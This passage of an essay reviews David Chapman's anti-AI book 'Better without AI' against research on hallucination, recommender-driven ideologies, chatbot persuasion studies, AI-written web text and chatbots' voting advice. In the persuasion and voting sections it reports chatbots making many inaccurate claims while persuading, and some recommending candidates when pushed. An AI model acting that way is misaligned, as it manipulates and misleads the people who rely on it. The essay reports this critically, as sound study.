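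Search does reduce factual errors a great deal. OpenAI (2025) reported in *New tools for building agents* that GPT-4o answered 38% of SimpleQA questions correctly from memory, while a version with web search answered 90% correctly. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions chosen because earlier models found them hard. Every question had a short answer that someone could find on the web, so the test was nearly ideal for search.

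The results were much worse for news. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025), in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, had journalists review about 3,000 answers from four chatbots that could search the web. A fifth had major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information. News changes quickly, and articles from different days contradict each other, so finding a relevant page is often not enough to give a correct answer.

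### Whether the defects are inherent

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that supports part of Chapman's claim. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by memorizing them. The researchers argue that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a model with only basic training should be expected to get at least a fifth of the birthdays wrong.

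But a model can decline to answer instead of guessing. Kalai and colleagues attribute the guessing to later training and testing, which commonly give a point for a right answer and nothing for admitting ignorance. When OpenAI announced the paper, it compared two of its small models on SimpleQA without search. The older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer about half the questions and got 26% wrong, with nearly as many right answers as o4-mini.

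False statements are therefore inherent in a system that must answer every question from memory. The problem is less inherent in neural networks generally, and Chapman's remedy depends on that, because RETRO, Atlas and the *TinyStories* models are all neural networks trained with backprop. Nobody has removed the uncertainty about which answer will be wrong.

His point about expense is less convincing now. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance had been falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. The most capable models are still very expensive to develop, partly because companies spend the savings on building stronger ones.

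### Whether a cure would be good

Chapman asks whether better text generators would be good or bad, which is an awkward question for such a firm opponent of AI. Unreliable chatbots mislead people who can't afford a lawyer, but they also give institutions a reason to keep people in charge. A hospital that catches its text generator inventing drug doses will have doctors check every answer, but it may stop checking if the generator is wrong only once in ten thousand answers.

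Some features of Chapman's design suit his aims, but others don't. People could read the library, correct it and remove dangerous material, and a network that remembered little might be less capable without the library. But Goedecke hopes for a model small enough to run on a phone all day at almost no cost, and a government would find millions of such copies much harder to shut down than a few data centers. Whoever controlled the library could also fill it with propaganda, which the network would present fluently and with sources.

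So far, companies have added search but kept the large network. Users get more accurate answers and so have more reason to rely on them, but the network is still too complicated for anyone to explain fully. By the reasoning of Chapman's book, this combination is more dangerous than the system he proposed.

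## Persuasion, polluted information and the case for stopping AI

The most developed disaster scenario in *Better without AI* centers on the recommender systems of Mooglebook, Chapman's composite of the large technology companies. These systems choose the posts, videos and advertisements each person sees, and the disaster could happen without chatbots.

### From recommendations to social collapse

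Mooglebook earns money from advertising, so it needs people to keep looking. Its engineers train the recommender to predict what will hold each person's attention and show them more of it. Suppose a school board changes its reading list. One parent posts the new list, and another posts that the board is plotting against families like theirs. The second post gets more angry replies, so the system shows it to more people. Other writers see what does well and imitate it. After many rounds, the successful posts amount to a worldview with its own villains and vocabulary, although nobody planned it. Chapman calls this an artificial ideology.

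People then act on the ideology by voting, protesting and arguing about it at work. Play Podcasts' links for Chapman's chapter on resisting such ideologies include a post in which the cryptocurrency company Coinbase calls itself "mission focused", meaning that it wanted staff to keep political causes out of work.

In the last step, newspapers, universities and government departments can no longer agree on what is happening, so they can't respond to it sensibly. Chapman thinks this kind of decline is "well under way" and could end in something like the dictatorships, genocides and world wars of the twentieth century. He also thinks it may already be too late to shut the systems down. None of this requires the software to want power. In a separate chapter, he argues that people who watch only for human-like agents will miss AI that does similar harm in inhuman ways.

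Chapman's claim about unplanned ideologies covers only recommender systems, but his claims about the last step are broader. He writes that AI systems nobody understands already make major social and cultural decisions, and he predicts that once-respected sources of information "will publish mysteriously persuasive nonsense". Text generators are the obvious tool for producing such nonsense, but he doesn't limit the prediction to them. Text generators could also supply Mooglebook with new posts much faster than people can. In a forum comment on the book, one reader describes such a scenario, in which text generators built to hold attention provoke people into political activism that leads to world war.

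A commenter on chavenet's MetaFilter post objected that Chapman counts recommender systems, web advertising and corporate behavior as "AI". The definition matters because shutting down ChatGPT would leave Mooglebook running.

### Whether chatbots change minds

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults discuss politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to persuade them, then rated the statement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

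The average version of the chat moved opinion by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move it by about 16 points, and by more than 26 among people who initially disagreed. Chatting with GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Giving participants a lot of information was the most effective of the eight strategies the researchers tried, ahead of storytelling and appeals to participants' moral values. Giving the model personal details about the participant, or training it on such details, added less than half a point. This fits poorly with Chapman's view that databases of personal information are a main resource for harmful AI. But recommenders use personal data to decide what someone sees, and this experiment didn't test that.

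The extra information was often wrong. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and nearly 30% were inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16% across the whole study. Lying doesn't seem to have made models more persuasive, because a model that the researchers told to make things up was no more convincing. The errors were probably a by-product of making so many claims.

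One part of the study resembles Mooglebook on a small scale. At each turn, a model produced at least 12 possible replies, and a second model chose the one it predicted would change the person's mind the most. With open-source models, this selection raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy is small, but it is the kind of side effect Chapman describes, since the researchers selected replies only for influence and did not ask for false claims.

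Newer models can persuade people better than skilled humans can. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, paid them to prepare for about eight hours and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more than that. AI's advantage seems to be speed. The systems wrote 294 words per reply almost at once, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the systems to roughly human length and pace, they did no better than debaters who had since been coached.

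Five to ten months later, AI's effect on people's opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What the trials leave out

These experiments provide good evidence that a chatbot can change someone's mind in a conversation, but much weaker evidence about how chatbots affect a whole country. The researchers paid people to take part, whereas someone at home can close the chat and do something else. In a real campaign, both sides can use chatbots, and the effects may partly cancel out. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* describes an experiment in which brief chats moved potential voters in three countries toward the candidate they had liked less. If both candidates' supporters did this to each other's voters, the election result might hardly change, though the public could end up believing more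 false things.

The trials could also underestimate the effect. Participants talked to a model a few times at most, but users may talk to the same chatbot every day for years. Hackenburg and colleagues don't know whether repeated conversations would maintain the effect or add to it. They also note that messages vary much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. By that reasoning, a mediocre persuader with Mooglebook's audience could matter more than a brilliant one that few people talk to.

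No trial can compare Britain with chatbots to an otherwise identical Britain without them, so Chapman's claim that a divided public leads to failing institutions has no experimental support. He could look for historical evidence, but institutions were losing public trust for many other reasons before text generators arrived.

### AI text on the web

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, analyzed more than five million web pages from 2019 to 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They used programs that detect signs of AI writing and corrected for the detectors' errors. To do this, they measured how often the detectors raised false alarms on pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text, and how often they missed AI text in samples of known origin. They estimated that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained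 text that AI had written or edited. The share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, nearly twice as fast as in the two years before.

But this figure includes AI text whether it is true or false. A dog walker's website counts the same as a site full of invented news, even if she only asked ChatGPT to fix her grammar. The share was lowest, at 11.6%, on the few hundred sites that other important sites link to most, such as the Internet Archive and the European Union's, and highest, at 27.5%, on the least connected sites. So far, AI text has spread least on the sites where Chapman's prediction about respected sources would be most alarming.

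Newspapers are a partial exception. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9% of them, mostly in small local papers.

### Wrong answers about voting

In 2026 a nonprofit called Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI services before the US midterm elections. The testers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions so that the questions would resemble what voters actually ask. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of a sample of October's answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and that 5.9% could have misled a voter into mistakes such as missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

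On these questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date a third of the time, Microsoft's Copilot a quarter of the time and ChatGPT a tenth of the time, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026), published by NPR. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got comparable results on the ordinary website. Differences this large suggest that much of the trouble comes from how companies set up their products, and that they could fix much of it without abandoning neural networks. Still, one wrong answer in ten is too many when an election office publishes the right one.

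Local and regional news outlets supplied 17% of the citations in the nonprofit's data, more than national outlets did. A chatbot can therefore repeat an error that another language model put into a local newspaper, and cite the newspaper as evidence.

In NPR's own test, four of five chatbots, when pushed, also gave lists of candidates to vote for. This is closer to Chapman's main fear than a wrong deadline is, because a voter can look up a deadline but has no way to check why a language model recommended one candidate.

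Chatbots did better in another comparison. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. Popular chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign governments and exposed users to fewer falsehoods than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the ordinary results. An error rate alone can't show that chatbots leave people worse informed, because people who don't ask a chatbot get their information elsewhere, possibly from a worse source.

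### Why he would shut AI down

Chapman has a more general reason for stopping AI, besides Mooglebook. In his introduction, he says people have come up with a few dozen reasonably detailed and plausible stories in which AI leads to disaster, and none in which it leads to a good outcome. He concludes that people should shut AI down unless they can find a specific path to a good outcome and have some confidence in taking it.

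In a forum discussion of the book, one reader flatly disagreed with the claim that there are no good scenarios. The reader's main hope was a hypothesis that AI systems will naturally form many of the same concepts as people, which would make it easier to give them goals that people approve of. Chapman could fairly answer that the hypothesis might be true but doesn't give people a way to bring about a good outcome.

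But Chapman requires only that a disaster be plausible, while he expects a good outcome to come with a path and some confidence that it will work. The numbers also partly reflect the years AI safety researchers have spent trying to imagine disasters. And Chapman himself writes that messy futures, both good and bad, are probably more likely than either extreme and easier to influence. People could reach a tolerable future of that kind by fixing problems as they appeared, without the path he asks for.

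Chapman's second argument avoids speculation about the future. He holds that existing and near-future AI is probably "net harmful", so people should shut it down now rather than hope to make it safe. To show net harm, he would have to count what people gain from AI as well as what they lose. The studies of persuasion and voting answers measure some of the losses, but they are not enough to calculate a total.

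### The seven actions

Chapman proposes seven kinds of action that are more modest than a shutdown, and most would be useful even if he is wrong about the apocalypse. Ending digital surveillance would deprive recommender systems of personal data. Secure computer systems would be harder for an AI, or a person using one, to take over. He wants scientists and engineers to investigate how current AI systems fail, and everyone to resist artificial ideologies. The other three actions are to mistrust machine learning, recognize that AI is probably net harmful, and give it a negative public image.

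Chapman considers machine learning unfixably unreliable, and when he tells people to mistrust it, he means they should deprecate, avoid, regulate and replace it. In programming, to deprecate something is to tell people to stop relying on it while it still works. A programmer following this advice would use ordinary code wherever it could do the job, and a voter would get the registration deadline from the election office rather than a chatbot.

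That advice is sensible for facts that are easy to look up, but it protects people less against persuasion. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people could hardly tell when their conversation partner was making false claims. They also note that labeling a message as AI-generated has not been found to make it less persuasive. Someone who mistrusts AI in general can still be persuaded when it presents 37 apparent facts in 15 minutes.

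Chapman wants to give AI a bad name so that companies have less reason to fund it. He says most of the money for AI research comes from the advertising industry, which may be paying mainly to improve its image and distract from the harm it does. This was a reasonable guess about Google and Facebook when they were showing off their AI research. It fits companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic badly, because they sell access to their models. Bad publicity would hurt them only if customers left or voters demanded laws.

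Chapman's book might even help AI developers. One commenter on MetaFilter hoped that it was not "criti-hype", meaning criticism that makes AI sound so powerful that its developers seem to deserve more money to control it. Another quoted an essay's argument that talk of all-powerful AI makes the product more attractive to executives. The charge only partly applies to Chapman, since he also calls the technology shoddy and error-prone. But according to Play Podcasts, he also writes of "unimaginably powerful evil artificial intelligences" that control people's brains, and such language could be used to promote AI.

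### Whether people would adapt, or agree to stop

The MetaFilter commenter who thought Chapman underrated human adaptability also accused him of treating people's behavior as predetermined. The persuasion trials give this objection some support, because most of the change in opinion had disappeared within a year. People forget, talk to their friends and return to their earlier views. But a recommender's influence continues beyond one conversation. Adaptability also only partly answers someone worried about disasters short of extinction, since humanity adapted to the world wars but tens of millions of people died first.

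A halt would also have to overcome a collective action problem. In the other forum discussion, a commenter argued that each developer has good reason to race ahead, even if everyone would be better off stopping. Someone else asked how racing could be rational if it was likely to kill the racers. That is a good objection if one expects extinction, but it doesn't help Chapman much, because in a moderate apocalypse a company or government might reasonably expect to survive and benefit while other people suffered most of the harm.

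One commenter suggested treaties like those against the spread of nuclear weapons, but thought AI development was probably too complex to monitor. Persuasive AI is even harder to monitor than the commenter supposed. Hackenburg and colleagues selected among a small open-source model's replies and made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can download models of that size and run them on a laptop, so an agreement among the large laboratories wouldn't remove them.

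Chapman's best answer is that most of his seven actions don't need everyone to agree. A single country can restrict the collection of personal data, and a single reader can stop using a feed that Mooglebook selects. Either step would somewhat reduce the harm from recommender systems, even if every AI lab kept building text generators.
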